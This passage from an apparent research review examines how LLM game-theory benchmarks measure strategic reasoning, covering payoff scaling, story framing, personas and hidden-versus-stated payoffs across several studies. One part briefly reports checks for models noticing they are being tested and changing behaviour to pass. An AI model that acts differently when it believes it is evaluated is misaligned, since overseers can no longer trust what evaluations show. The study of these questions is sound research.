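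Each model played ten-round games against a copy of itself in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic, for a total of 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions. The prompt gave each player a cooperative or selfish persona, in the same proportions at every scale. The table shows the models' cooperation rates at five of the ten scales, and the largest difference in rate between any two of the ten.

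| | × 0.01 | × 0.1 | × 1 | × 10 | × 1,000 | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 38% | 45% | 44% | 40% | 8 points |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 54% | 58% | 63% | 65% | 24 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79% | 69% | 77% | 75% | 68% | 19 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 48% | 49% | 42% | 42% | 41% | 10 points |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 44% | 81% | 88% | 87% | 64 points |

Some gap would appear by chance even if scale made no difference, so Han and colleagues shuffled the scale labels among the games 2,000 times and recalculated the gap each time. Gaps as large as the real ones almost never appeared, even for Claude. The researchers also repeated four of the Gemini conditions, and the cooperation rates were within 4 points of the originals.

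A sensible player could change its choices when the penalties are rescaled. Han and colleagues point out that the prediction of no change holds only if the stated penalties are all that the player values. The prompt describes a police interrogation, and the player may also care about things in that story that don't scale with the penalties. Suppose it dislikes betraying a partner as much as it dislikes 3 penalty points. At the original scale, defecting saves 2 points against a cooperator and 4 against a defector, so the player would cooperate with a partner it expected to cooperate. At ten times the scale, defecting saves 20 or 40 points, so the player would always defect. At a tenth of the scale, it would always cooperate.

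A player with a fixed dislike of betrayal should therefore cooperate less as the payoffs grow. A player who makes fewer mistakes at higher stakes should also defect more, at least if it treats each round separately. Either account could explain Qwen's small decline in cooperation, but neither explains the two largest effects, because GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok cooperated much more at the larger scales.

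Grok's cooperation rate was also uneven, at 88% for ten times the original scale, 65% for a hundred times and 87% for a thousand times. A steady response to higher stakes wouldn't produce that dip, so Grok may have been reacting to the particular numbers in the prompt.

Much of the change occurred at or below the original scale, where some penalties are decimals. Han and colleagues suggest that models may handle such numbers differently because payoffs below 1 are rare in text. They tested one simple version of this idea on Gemini by writing the decimals with three places instead of two. This changed cooperation by only about 1 point. Moving from a tenth of the original scale to the full scale, with three decimal places throughout, changed it by nearly 10. The study did not include a version that ranked the outcomes in words without numbers.

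Averaging across the models hides much of the effect of scale, because their cooperation rates moved in different directions. The average cooperation rate varied by 15 points across the scales, while the individual models' rates varied by 25 points on average. A benchmark that reports one average at one scale would miss most of this variation.

The effect of scale also varied with the language of the prompt. It was largest in English for four of the five models, and Grok's cooperation in English varied by about 86 points. But the prompts are not exact translations. The Arabic and Chinese versions describe the numbers as penalties and then tell the player to maximise its reward. For a model that took this to mean getting the highest number, cooperating would be the dominant strategy. We therefore can't attribute the differences between languages to language alone. Comparisons between scales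 within one language are sound, since the wording stays the same.

The result applies to answers given with practically no written reasoning, since each model used about 80,000 output tokens for 40,000 decisions, or two per decision. We don't know whether the effect would persist if the models first compared the penalties in writing.

### The same payoffs in five settings

Lorè and Heydari tested the effect of the story by placing their four games in five settings: a summit between heads of state, a meeting between two chief executives, talks between industry leaders about environmental rules, a conversation between colleagues competing for a promotion, and a chat between friends. One prompt described the setting and another gave the payoffs. They ran each of the 20 combinations 300 times on each model and asked for a choice without an explanation.

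GPT-3.5 mostly defected, even in Harmony. Its cooperation depended more on the setting than on the game. In the setting with competing colleagues, its choices did not differ significantly between the four games.

GPT-4 was much more consistent. It always cooperated with a friend. In the other settings, it mostly defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken and mostly cooperated in the Stag Hunt and Harmony. These are the best responses to a partner who cooperates, but a model that looked for the largest number would make the same choices. The highest payoff is 10 in all four games, and a player can get it only by defecting in the first two and only by cooperating in the other two. When asked to explain its choice in a Stag Hunt, GPT-4 called the game "a classic example of the prisoner's dilemma" but still cooperated, so a correct choice didn't mean it had recognised the game.

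Lorè and Heydari also calculated how much each setting and each game helped to predict a model's choices. On average, a setting mattered about three times as much as a game for GPT-3.5, about a third as much for GPT-4, and about as much for LLaMa-2.

However, both influences on GPT-3.5 were weak. In this kind of analysis, the scores for all the games and settings add up to a measure of overall fit, on which 1 is a perfect prediction. The totals are about 0.05 for GPT-3.5, 0.46 for LLaMa-2 and 0.88 for GPT-4. So although the story influenced GPT-3.5 more than the payoffs did, knowing both would be little help in predicting what it would do.

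### When a story may change the right choice

Lorè and Heydari argue that the setting shouldn't matter as long as the incentives stay the same. But a setting may change the incentives, because most people care more about a friend than about a rival firm. In an earlier experiment that Lorè and Heydari cite, people made different decisions when a game had a Wall Street framing than when it had a community framing.

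The reply is reasonable, but we can check whether it explains GPT-4's behaviour. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two friends who cooperate get 5 points each, two who defect get 3 each, and a lone defector gets 10 while the cooperator gets 2. Suppose a player values a friend's points exactly as much as its own. If the friend cooperates, cooperating is worth 5 + 5 = 10 and defecting is worth 10 + 2 = 12, so the player should defect. To prefer cooperating in that case, it would have to value the friend's points more than 5/3 times as much as its own.

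GPT-4 cooperated with friends in the Stag Hunt, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. Trust is a good reason to cooperate only in the Stag Hunt, so it doesn't explain the choice either.

Constant cooperation makes sense if the player values loyalty itself at more than 5 points, the most that defecting can gain in any of the four games. GPT-4's explanation fits this. It wrote that the friendship "would carry weight beyond this interaction", although the game was a single event. It also described benefiting the friendship as the players' "ultimate goal", while its explanation for the business setting referred to maximising profit. The prompts therefore seem to have changed the players' goals as well as their surroundings, and if so, making a different choice is not an error.

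Rescaling the payoffs could test this explanation. If loyalty is worth 8 points to a player, it outweighs a gain of 5 but not a gain of 500. A model that kept cooperating with a friend at any scale would need a different justification, and a model whose choices changed erratically, as Grok's did, would probably have no justification for them.

We can now separate the changes that should make no difference from those that might.

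| Change | Should the choice stay the same? |
|---|---|
| Order or letters of the options | Yes, if one action is dominant. In a coordination game, they can serve as a cue. |
| Units of the payoffs | Yes, if the player values only the points. |
| Language | Yes, if the translation keeps the same goal and payoffs. |
| Heads of state instead of chief executives | Yes, if both have the same stated goal and no other concerns. |
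| Talks about environmental rules | Not necessarily. The outcome may affect people outside the game. |
| Friends or rivals | Not necessarily. The player may value the other's points or the relationship. |

A model that changes its choice in a Prisoner's Dilemma because the options are labelled with different letters has made a mistake, whatever it values. If the prompt describes the players as friends or rivals, a test can show a mistake only if the prompt also specifies what the players care about and the model's choice departs from that.

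### Stories that still contain the numbers

*TMGBench* asks the model to find the equilibria as a spectator, which reduces the influence of the model's own values. GPT-4o wrote five stories about two characters for each of the 144 types of game, 720 in all, and people reviewed them. The stories cover 20 topics, including business, law and transport, and are typically 200 to 450 words long.

Several models did worse on the stories than on the bare matrices, including o3-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude had the largest drop, in games with no equilibrium unless the players randomise. It solved 86% of these games as matrices, but its score on the stories was less than a quarter of that.

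It would be easy to conclude that these models can't work out incentives from a description. But the stories still contain the numbers, at least if the example printed in the paper is typical. The instructions to GPT-4o also told it to include the payoffs in each story. In the example, Sarah owns a small coffee shop and Mark owns a large chain. The story gives each outcome in words and adds a number from 1 to 4 for each character:

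| | Mark stays put | Mark expands |
|---|---|---|
| **Sarah keeps her prices** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |
| **Sarah lowers her prices** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma with the actions rearranged. Lowering prices is dominant for Sarah and staying put is dominant for Mark, so each gets 2 in equilibrium, although another outcome would give each of them 3.

The story describes the outcome worth 2 to each character as "moderate success", while in the outcome worth 3 both "would face challenges". A reader who went by these descriptions would rank the two outcomes in the opposite order to their payoffs.

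A separate list of Sarah's preferences, printed with the story, contradicts the matrix. In the list, keeping her prices is worth 3 to her if Mark stays put and 1 if he expands, which makes more sense for a small shop facing a large competitor. With those preferences, Mark still stays put, but Sarah's best response is to keep her prices. A model that reasoned correctly from the list would give an answer that doesn't match the matrix.

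We can't tell from one faulty story how many of the 720 have the same problem, but this one passed human review, so faulty stories may have caused some of the drop. A high score would also be hard to interpret, because a model could pick out the eight numbers and ignore the story.

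## The argument that stated payoffs overstate inference about incentives

Someone negotiating a salary or setting a shop's prices doesn't get a table of what everyone stands to gain. A model in a typical test does. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* even shows the model the payoff matrix again in every round. Critics can object that such a test skips part of what makes a choice strategic. Their argument goes like this:

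1. In real situations, a player usually has to work out what each side gains or loses by each action, which is incentive inference.
2. A test with stated payoffs does this work for the model.
3. A model that is bad at incentive inference can therefore still get a high score.
4. So a high score is evidence that the model can use the payoffs it sees, but not that it could have worked them out.

On this view, the score may be accurate, but reading it as a measure of strategic reasoning in general overstates what it shows.

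### Who makes the argument

The full argument is a reconstruction. Researchers have published parts of it, mostly while making other points. Manoranjan and Gaikwad come closest to stating it in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, where they write that most earlier evaluations focus on two-player games, "leaving payoff representation unexamined". They claim that researchers haven't properly studied how the presentation of payoffs affects choices, which is weaker than claiming that the scores are misleading.

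Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025) support the first premise in *EconEvals*. They argue that standard evaluations are poorly suited to economic decisions, partly because such decisions often require learning about the environment. For example, a firm may not know how demand responds to its prices until it has tried some. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, also calls unknown payoffs "the practically relevant case", but only in passing, to introduce an extension of a theorem.

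Other complaints about these tests sound similar but make different points. Cobben and colleagues want to measure safety in realistic, high-stakes situations, and they object that earlier benchmarks use abstract games to measure capability. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that making a valid measurement is harder than ranking models. As evidence, it lists errors in its own first release, including a wrong equilibrium target and default values that the software recorded as choices.

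Lyu and colleagues make the kind of broad claim that the argument targets. They write that their matrix games foster strategic reasoning because the model must "consider mutual incentives". They also write that the model must act "based solely on an abstract payoff table". Since that table is in the prompt, considering the other player's incentives means reading that player's payoffs from it.

### Degrees of explicitness

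Prompts can state payoffs more or less explicitly, so a model may have to do all, some or none of the inference itself. Suppose two bakeries on the same square are deciding whether to open on Sundays. If both stay closed, each makes $300 over the weekend. A bakery that opens pays $200 in wages and, if the other stays closed, also takes in all of the other's $300.

| How explicit | What the prompt tells a bakery | What the bakery still has to work out |
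|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Both closed: $300 each. Both open: $100 each. Only one open: $400 for that one, $0 for the other. | Nothing about incentives |
| Rules | The $300, the $200 in wages and who gets the customers | The payoffs, by arithmetic |
| Ranking in words | Opening alone is best and staying closed alone is worst. Both opening is worse than both staying closed. | How large the differences are |
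| Story | Customers go to whichever bakery is open. Staff want extra pay on Sundays. | Which outcomes are better, and for whom |
| Trial and error | Last weekend's profit | Everything, by trying both options |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and opening is dominant. The ranking in words is enough to show that, since dominance depends only on the order of the payoffs. But the story alone doesn't determine the answer, because staying closed is dominant if Sunday wages cost more than the extra customers bring in. Removing the numbers can therefore leave the question without a right answer, unless the story makes the order of the outcomes clear.

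*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tested models in a three-bidder auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the item is worth $30 to a bidder. If the highest rival bid is $27, bidding $30 earns $3 and bidding $25 earns nothing. If the highest rival bid is $20, either bid wins and pays $20. Bidding less than $30 can lose the item but never lowers the price, and bidding more can only add wins that cost over $30. Bidding exactly $30 is therefore dominant.

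The models' most common written plan was to bid just below the item's value to keep a profit margin. That makes sense when winners pay their own bids, but not in this auction. When a plan named an amount, the bid matched it almost exactly. A plan may not show how a model reached its bid, but these models seem to have misread the incentives and bid accordingly. A test that stated the payoff for each combination of bids could have missed this failure.

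Another version of the prompt described what happens when a bidder wins and when it loses, and the average gap between bid and value fell from $3.20 to $1.29. It also included the fact that the bid doesn't set the price, so we can't attribute the improvement to the description of the payoffs alone. The four models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are now old, and Zhu and colleagues chose them because they still made mistakes. More capable models already bid close to the item's value. In 45% of their plans, they explained why this was safe, compared with 2.7% for the older models.

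In a scenario from Cobben and colleagues, a defence minister decides whether to limit autonomous weapons or accelerate their development, while a rival state makes the same choice. The text ranks the minister's outcomes in words, with accelerating alone as "my best outcome" and limiting alone as "by far my worst case". It also states that both sides end up worse off if both accelerate than if both hold back. A model can find the minister's dominant action from these phrases as easily as from a table. The rival's ranking takes a little more inference because the text gives it less directly.

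*Generative Agents for Multi-Agent Autoformalization of Interaction Scenarios* (2024) uses descriptions that depend more on general knowledge, such as two prisoners who "receive minor sentences" if both stay silent. Many sets of numbers would fit such a description, so the researchers had no single correct matrix to compare with a model's answer. They checked only whether the model's payoffs met the conditions for the intended game.

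*When Identity Overrides Incentives* has a condition in which the model sees only a narrative and must infer the incentives, but its sample narratives nearly give the answer. In one, a trade embargo makes clean production impossible and raises the profits from polluting to seven times their normal level. The narrative also calls polluting "the only economically viable option", so the model playing the industrialist has almost nothing to infer. The model playing the environmental activist must infer more, because the story doesn't mention what a campaign would cost or achieve.

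In the benchmarks of Fish and colleagues, a model has to learn by trial and error. It runs a simplified business task for 100 periods and gets feedback after each one. In the pricing task, for example, it has to discover how demand responds to its prices. *EcoGym* (2026) similarly withholds the rules of its simulated economies, so a model has to form hypotheses and test them by acting. Fish and colleagues deliberately left out other strategic players, so their benchmarks test whether a model can learn about incentives but not whether it can predict an opponent.

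Kang combines the two. In one version of the theory, the players in a repeated game see each other's moves, but each learns about payoffs only from those it receives, which vary randomly around an average. Kang proves that under certain conditions their play still comes close to a Nash equilibrium in the long run, and simulations with Qwen 3.5-27B supported the theory's predictions. Even here, a player has to estimate only its own payoffs. It predicts the other players' moves from their past moves, without needing to know their payoffs.

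### How two-action games hide misreadings

An invented example shows how much a test with stated payoffs could miss. Suppose a model reads the incentives in a description correctly 60% of the time. When it does, it chooses the best response 95% of the time. When it misreads them, it guesses between two actions. With stated payoffs, it scores 95%. Without them, it scores

0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.57 + 0.20 = 0.77

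The model misunderstands two situations in five, yet its score falls by only 18 points, to 77%, because lucky guesses between the two actions account for 20 points. With ten actions, lucky guesses would account for only 4 points, and the score would be 61%. A test with two actions therefore hides much of the problem even after researchers remove the stated payoffs.

If we knew that the model guessed after every misreading, we could use its score to calculate how often it reads a game correctly. Guessing earns 50%, so the share of correct readings would be (0.77 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50) = 0.60. But the model may instead act confidently on its wrong reading.

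Suppose a model reads the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma correctly 60% of the time, and 95% of the time chooses the dominant action in the game it thinks it is playing. If it mistakes the other 40% for Deadlock, a related game in which both players do better if both defect, it still scores 95%, because defecting is dominant in both games. The score then doesn't reveal the misreadings. If it instead reverses the incentives, for example by reading penalties as rewards, it chooses correctly in only 5% of the misread cases and scores 0.57 + 0.40 × 0.05 = 59%. The same rate of correct reading can therefore produce any score from 59% to 95%. To tell these cases apart, a researcher could ask the model how it ranks the outcomes, or choose games in which the likely misreadings lead to different actions.

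### Replies to the criticism

Researchers can answer that they deliberately isolate one step of the choice. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) proposes a benchmark that would present each game in several settings. It recommends that every prompt include the payoff matrix, or enough information to reconstruct it exactly, so that only the setting changes.

A test with stated payoffs can also check whether a model is able to use incentives before a harder test requires it to find them. Fish and colleagues use a similar check in their study of how models handle conflicting goals, such as efficiency and equality. They give each model a competency score, which measures how well it pursues a single clear goal in the same or a very similar task. They argue that a model that can't pursue one clear goal can't be expected to trade off two in a meaningful way.

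This is a good defence of the tests, as long as researchers claim only that the model usually finds the best response when it sees the payoffs. But anyone who makes it also accepts the critics' conclusion that the tests don't show that the model reasons well about incentives.

Failures with stated payoffs are informative even if successes prove little. A model that can't find a best response with every payoff in front of it is unlikely to do better when it also has to work the payoffs out. In the invented example, even perfect incentive inference couldn't raise the score above 95%. The criticism therefore doesn't undermine results such as those of Sobotka and colleagues, who found broken links between models' beliefs and their actions in games with stated payoffs. However, this reply defends only low scores, so these tests will become less informative as models improve and low scores become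 rarer.

The failure must also come from poor reasoning. Cobben and colleagues write that the failures they found are "informative precisely because the setting is clean". But they scored models by utilitarian accuracy, so in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a model that understands the incentives and maximizes its own payoff will be scored as failing. The 34% success rate that Nie and colleagues reported on small anonymous matrices is better evidence of a reasoning problem, though trouble with the answer format may have lowered it.

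A third defence is that bare matrices can make models look worse than they are. Sun and colleagues suggest that realistic games aren't always harder, because "strategic inference based on textual content can sometimes replace explicit computation". Coordination games are the clearest case. Two players who must pick the same option without communicating can't tell from equal payoffs which one to pick. Cobben and colleagues found that models matched 85% of the time in scenarios of this kind with stated payoffs, compared with 50% for random choice, so something other than the numbers must have helped.

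The order of the options accounted for part of the models' success. When the researchers randomised the order, the success rate fell by 10.5 percentage points on average. The models still scored about 25 points above chance, which suggests that they were using the content of the stories. However, each model was playing a copy of itself, so a shared quirk could also have produced agreement.

*The control of game form recognition in experiments* (Chou, McConnell and colleagues, 2025) describes a precedent from research on people. In experiments from the 2000s, two people each chose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever was closer to two thirds of the average won. With only two players, the lower number always wins. If they choose 50 and 60, for example, the target is about 37, and 50 is closer. Choosing zero can therefore never lose, but many people chose something else, and some researchers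 concluded that people are unable to think strategically.

Chou and colleagues found that many of the participants hadn't understood how choices led to outcomes and payoffs. Participants given a simpler, equivalent game in a familiar setting chose the dominant action. So poor play in an abstract game doesn't prove that a player lacks strategic ability. But the result also supports the critics, because the abstract version gave people the rules and left them to work out the incentives, which is where they went wrong. In people at least, understanding incentives and acting on them are separate abilities, so a test that states the incentives can measure only whether a player acts on them.

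If a story can improve a model's choices, a low score on a bare matrix isn't always an upper limit on how well the model would do elsewhere. An upper limit is most plausible when one action is dominant, because clues about the other player's choice can't change the best response. In a coordination game, a player needs those clues to predict what the other player will do, and a bare matrix leaves most of them out.

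## Experiments that compare shown and hidden payoffs

The most direct way to test the criticism is to give a model the same game twice, once with the payoffs stated and once with them hidden. Hidden payoffs still determine which choices are correct, but the model sees only a description of the situation. Two groups of researchers published such comparisons in early 2026, and both found that showing the numbers changed the models' choices a great deal. It is harder to tell how much of the change came from incentive inference, because the numbers may also have changed the models' goals.

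### Environmental games with and without a payoff table

For *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad built 53 environmental scenarios with four players. For each one, they chose the equilibrium, set payoffs to produce it, and then wrote a story to match. In 41 scenarios the equilibrium is green, meaning the industrialist produces cleanly, the government regulates, the activist campaigns and the citizen buys green products. In the other 12, the equilibrium is polluting, and all four do the opposite.

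Each scenario came in four versions. The players either had a persona, a short description of a role and its motives, or were only numbered players in "a strategic game". They either saw a table of payoffs for all 16 combinations of actions or had to rely on the story. The same model chose for all four players, in separate prompts that didn't show the other players' choices. The researchers tested four small open models (Qwen2.5 7B and 32B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) and ran every scenario five times per version. A game counted as a success only if the four choices formed a Nash equilibrium.

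Here are the success rates without personas:

| | Green scenarios, payoffs hidden | Green scenarios, payoffs shown | Polluting scenarios, payoffs hidden | Polluting scenarios, payoffs shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B | 96.1% | 16.6% | 0% | 90.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 95.6% | 52.7% | 6.7% | 65.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 98.0% | 50.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 8B | 97.6% | 93.2% | 0% | 0% |

Showing Qwen 32B the payoffs had opposite effects in the polluting and green scenarios. In the polluting scenarios, it reached the equilibrium in 54 of 60 games when it saw the payoffs and in none when it didn't. In the green scenarios, seeing the same table cut its success rate from 96.1% to 16.6%.

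Qwen's 96.1% doesn't prove that it could infer incentives from a story. A model that always picked the environmentally friendly action would score 100% in the green scenarios and 0% in the polluting ones without reading the stories. Llama came close to this pattern whether or not it saw the payoffs.

The 90% is weaker evidence than it looks for a similar reason. A model that always picked the polluting action when it saw a table would get 100% in the polluting scenarios and 0% in the green ones. If we weight the two kinds of scenario equally, Qwen 32B averaged 48% with hidden payoffs and 53% with stated ones. Stating the payoffs mostly changed which kind of scenario it got right. When all the games are pooled, its score fell from 74% to 33%, but only because there are more than three times as many green scenarios as polluting ones.

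The wording of the actions may have contributed to the failures. In every scenario, the prompt describes polluting as "Maximize profit via lax pollution controls" and clean production as accepting lower short-term margins. In green scenarios, the payoff table can contradict these descriptions. In one, clean production earns the industrialist 10.1 points on average and polluting loses 1.8. Llama identified the difference and chose clean production. A model that relied on the descriptions would have polluted, even with the correct payoffs in the prompt.

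### Four correct choices at once

The scoring rule also exaggerates the swings. If each of the four players chooses correctly with probability p, and their choices are independent, all four are correct with probability p⁴. A joint success rate of 16.6% corresponds to about 64% for each player, and 90% corresponds to about 97%, so a 33-point change in individual accuracy can produce a 73-point change in the joint score. Guessing would produce any particular combination one time in sixteen.

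These conversions are rough because the four roles face different incentives and one model's answers to the same story are unlikely to be independent. Some green scenarios also seem to have more than one equilibrium. With payoffs shown and no personas, Qwen 32B reached an equilibrium 34 times in the green scenarios, but one of the paper's tables lists only 10 green outcomes for it in that condition.

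By the same reasoning, a joint score of zero can hide a fair amount of correct inference. With hidden payoffs and no personas, all four of Qwen 32B's players went green in only 9 of the 60 games where polluting was the equilibrium, and they split in the other 51. If the players were alike and independent, each went green about 62% of the time, compared with 99% in the green scenarios. The stories had apparently moved more than a third of the choices towards the equilibrium, but at that rate all four players would reach it together in only about one game in fifty. Success rates for each role would therefore be more useful than joint scores.

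### What personas add

When the players had personas, no model reached the polluting equilibrium in any game with stated payoffs. Without personas, Qwen 32B had reached it in 90% of them. In the green scenarios with stated payoffs, personas raised Qwen 32B's success rate from 16.6% to 74.6%. Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that an assigned identity can override explicit incentives.

But the personas contain incentives of their own. The industrialist likes profit but is told that "repeated scandals could invite harsh regulation", although the game lasts one round and the payoff table doesn't include later regulation. The activist is told that staying silent risks losing momentum. A player who takes these descriptions seriously has a reason to deviate from the choice the table favors. The polluting equilibrium needs all four players, so one activist who campaigns is enough to break it.

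A reply from Qwen 7B suggests that personas did not always outweigh payoffs. Playing the industrialist with both a persona and a payoff table, the model chose to pollute and cited the payoffs of 15 and 14. Its choice matched the equilibrium, but the game would still have counted as a failure if any of the other three players had chosen the green option.

The paper also reports that with personas, more than 99% of the equilibria that models reached were green. This adds little to the success rates, which already show that the models reached hardly any equilibria in the polluting scenarios. For Qwen 32B without personas and with stated payoffs, the polluting share of equilibria is 88.6% in the text but 54 out of 88, or 61%, in the tables.

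To test whether the wording mattered, the researchers tried seven versions of the personas. The versions led to an average of 2.2 to 2.4 different outcomes per scenario, and to five in some scenarios. One version added the instruction, quoted earlier, to maximise the numerical payoff. We would most like to know whether that instruction brought the players closer to equilibrium, but a count of different outcomes doesn't measure this.

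### Stories, stories with numbers, and numbers alone

Cobben and colleagues ran a larger comparison with stronger models. Their benchmark, GT-HarmBench, has 1,535 scenarios, which GPT-5.1 generated from a public repository of AI risks. The scenarios cover six two-player games: the Prisoner's Dilemma (490 scenarios), Chicken (379), the Stag Hunt (317), Coordination (180), Battle of the Sexes (141) and No Conflict (28), in which one action is best for both players whatever the other does. The researchers tested fifteen models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and each played against a copy of itself.

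The researchers presented the games as stories alone, as stories with numerical payoffs, and as payoff matrices with no story and actions called A and B. Adding numbers to the stories raised Nash accuracy in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken by 7.7 percentage points on average and lowered utilitarian accuracy by 10.6. In Prisoner's Dilemmas shown only as matrices, Nash accuracy averaged 0.912, compared with 0.32 in the stories.

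The averages cover very different models. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, utilitarian accuracy is the share of games in which both copies cooperate, and Nash accuracy is the share in which both defect.

| | Story: both cooperate | Story: both defect | Matrix only: both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 1% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 9% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 21% | 100% |
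| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 6% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 5% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 65% | 93% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 91% | 100% |

Claude Opus 4.5 went from almost always cooperating to always defecting, while Grok 4.1 Fast defected in nearly every game either way. Adding numbers to the stories lowered utilitarian accuracy by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 models, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models, but had essentially no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B.

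Most of the change came from removing the story rather than adding the numbers. Across the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, Nash accuracy was about 30 points higher with the bare matrix than with the story alone, and adding numbers to the story accounts for only about a quarter of that difference. The story with numbers and the bare matrix both state every payoff, so the gap between them can't be explained by the model having to infer incentives.

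Chicken lowers these averages. Nash accuracy in that game was 13% with the stories and slightly lower with the matrix. In its equilibria without randomising, one player gives way and the other does not, which two copies of the same model can hardly coordinate. A low score in Chicken is therefore weak evidence about whether the models understood the incentives.

### Rankings hidden in the story

Even the first step, adding numbers to the story, removes less inference than it seems to. As the previous section explained, the weapons scenario ranks the defence minister's outcomes in words, which is enough to show without numbers that accelerating is dominant. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended accelerating and Claude Opus 4.5 recommended limits, but there is little reason to think that Claude misread the incentives.

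Some stories are even more explicit. In one, two psychiatrists run the same drug trial at different hospitals, and each must decide whether to explain every risk to patients or rush them into signing. The narrator ranks all four outcomes, from the best, rushing patients while the colleague explains the risks, to the worst, explaining the risks while the colleague rushes.

People can recover the type of game from such stories. Two members of the research team classified 30 scenarios without seeing the payoffs and agreed on 26. This helps the benchmark because it makes wrong answers easier to recognise, but it also means that the experiment mainly compares incentives stated in words with incentives stated in numbers. The story version usually gives a ranking in words, and the model rarely has to work out from general knowledge who gains and who loses.

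The Coordination games show how a score can rise when the prompt gives numerical payoffs, for reasons unrelated to those payoffs. The payoffs are equal, so they give players no basis for choosing which option to match on. Yet the success rate rose from about 79% with the stories to 97% with the bare matrix, probably because the labels A and B offer an obvious choice.

The label-order test from the previous section supports this. When the options were in random order, GPT-4o fell from 69% to 52%, close to chance, and Qwen3 30B fell from 88% to 67%. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost only 3 to 6 points, so they probably relied more on the content of the story.

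### Numbers can change the goal

Claude Sonnet 4.5 defected in 9% of Prisoner's Dilemma stories and in every bare matrix. These scores can't distinguish between two explanations. The model may have misunderstood the incentives in most of the stories, or it may have understood them and decided that its own side's payoff wasn't all that mattered.

For Claude, the second explanation is far more likely. When Cobben and colleagues asked it to classify the games, it was right 91% of the time, and it identified the Nash equilibrium 87% of the time. Those figures cover all six games, not just the Prisoner's Dilemma, but a model that understood so many of the games is very unlikely to have misread nine out of ten Prisoner's Dilemmas.

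Cooperation is also not a mistake for a model that cares equally about both sides and expects its partner to cooperate, since mutual cooperation yields the highest total payoff in all 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas. The stories mention people outside the game, such as patients, voters and civilians, whom the matrix leaves out. The models may have had another reason to consider those people because they were advising someone else rather than playing for themselves.

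The models' written reasoning fits this account. In more than 12,000 decisions by four models, arguments about maximising one's own payoff were 27 percentage points less common when the outcome was best for both sides together, and arguments about total welfare were 21 points more common. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model that has decided to cooperate will naturally mention the common good.

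The clearest example comes from the environmental games, where Qwen 7B, a small model, played an industrialist during an economic crisis, with a persona and hidden payoffs. It correctly wrote that polluting would bring high short-term payoffs, but chose clean production for the sake of sustainability, reputation and its role. The choice was scored as wrong even though the model had inferred the incentive correctly.

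Manoranjan and Gaikwad's prompts make the two explanations especially hard to separate. The prompts that showed the payoffs also instructed the players to identify a Nash equilibrium, while those that hid the payoffs instructed them to infer the incentives from the scenario. The version without personas also included an instruction to use best-response reasoning, so removing a persona changed the goal too. The jump from 0% to 90% therefore combines the effects of the payoff table and the instruction, and we can't say how large either effect would be alone.

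### Numbers can signal an exercise

A model may also infer from a payoff matrix what kind of question it is answering. If the question looks like homework, the model may give the textbook solution, although it could pursue a quite different goal in real negotiations.

Cobben and colleagues checked whether models recognised that they were being tested. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether a model's reasoning showed it noticing the test and changing its behaviour to pass, and found this in 9 of 2,666 samples. But a model can treat a question as a textbook exercise without writing that someone is evaluating it. For example, it might start by naming the game and looking for the dominant action.

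The names of the actions are another possible signal, because they change along with the numbers. The actions have names such as "limit" and "accelerate" in the stories, but are called A and B in the matrices. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* isolates the effect of names by keeping the payoffs visible and the goal the same. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with actions called Cooperate and Defect, Llama 3 70B and the 32 and 72 billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models cooperated in every round when they answered without reasoning. Renaming the actions Circle and Square lowered their cooperation to between 36% and 52%. Deleting the prompt's statement of the equilibrium, the confound mentioned earlier, made little difference.

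The names mattered less when the models reasoned in writing. Llama 3 70B defected almost every time when it reasoned this way, even with the original names. So the effect may be small in models that reason before answering, as most of the strongest now do.

These models still did not play well when the loaded words were removed. The same researchers generated 48 two-by-two games with random payoffs and neutral labels. Qwen 72B came close to an equilibrium in 42% of them and Llama 70B in none. The paper attributes the failure in the Prisoner's Dilemma to "a word-triggered circuit rather than missing competence", but the results from the random games suggest that the models also lacked competence.

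### Replacing numbers with a ranking

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (August 2026) come closer to holding the goal fixed. They told models to maximise their own points in one-shot games, then told them how similar the other player's decision-making was to theirs. Without the information about similarity, eight of the nine models defected essentially every time in the Prisoner's Dilemma. GPT-4o, by far the oldest, chose more or less at random.

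In most of the models, high similarity led to cooperation. The argument they used can be reduced to a small calculation. Two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 1, a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Suppose the model thinks that the other player will make the same choice with probability s and will otherwise defect. Cooperating is then worth

s × 2 + (1 − s) × 0 = 2s

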